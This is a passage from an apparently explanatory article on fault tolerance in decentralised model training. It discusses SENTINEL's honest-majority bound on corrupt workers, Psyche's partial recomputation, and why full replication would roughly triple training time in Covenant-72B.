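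SENTINEL also needs an honest majority at every stage of the model. If the organisers assign workers to p stages at random, with d workers at each, the paper guarantees such majorities with probability 1 − ε as long as the total number of corrupt workers is at most

dp/2 − p√((d/2) ln(p/ε))

For 16 stages of 100 workers and 99% confidence, the formula allows about 490 corrupt workers out of 1,600. For 16 stages of eight workers, the size of the main test, the result is negative, so the formula provides no guarantee. The tests avoided this problem by fixing the number of corrupt workers at each stage. With random assignment and 37.5% of workers corrupt, as in some of the tests, about a third of the stages would lack an honest majority.

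None of these runs computed every gradient several times and chose the result by vote. Psyche comes closest, since its design has participants recompute some of each other's work, but Nous Research calls a practical implementation an open problem. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the Consilience run as an initial test of whether such large models can train over ordinary internet connections.

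The extra training time alone would make full replication unattractive. In Covenant-72B, each round had 20 minutes of computation and about 70 seconds of communication, so computation took up roughly 94.5% of the time. Running three copies of every computation would have made the same training take almost three times as long and guaranteed protection against only one corrupt participant.
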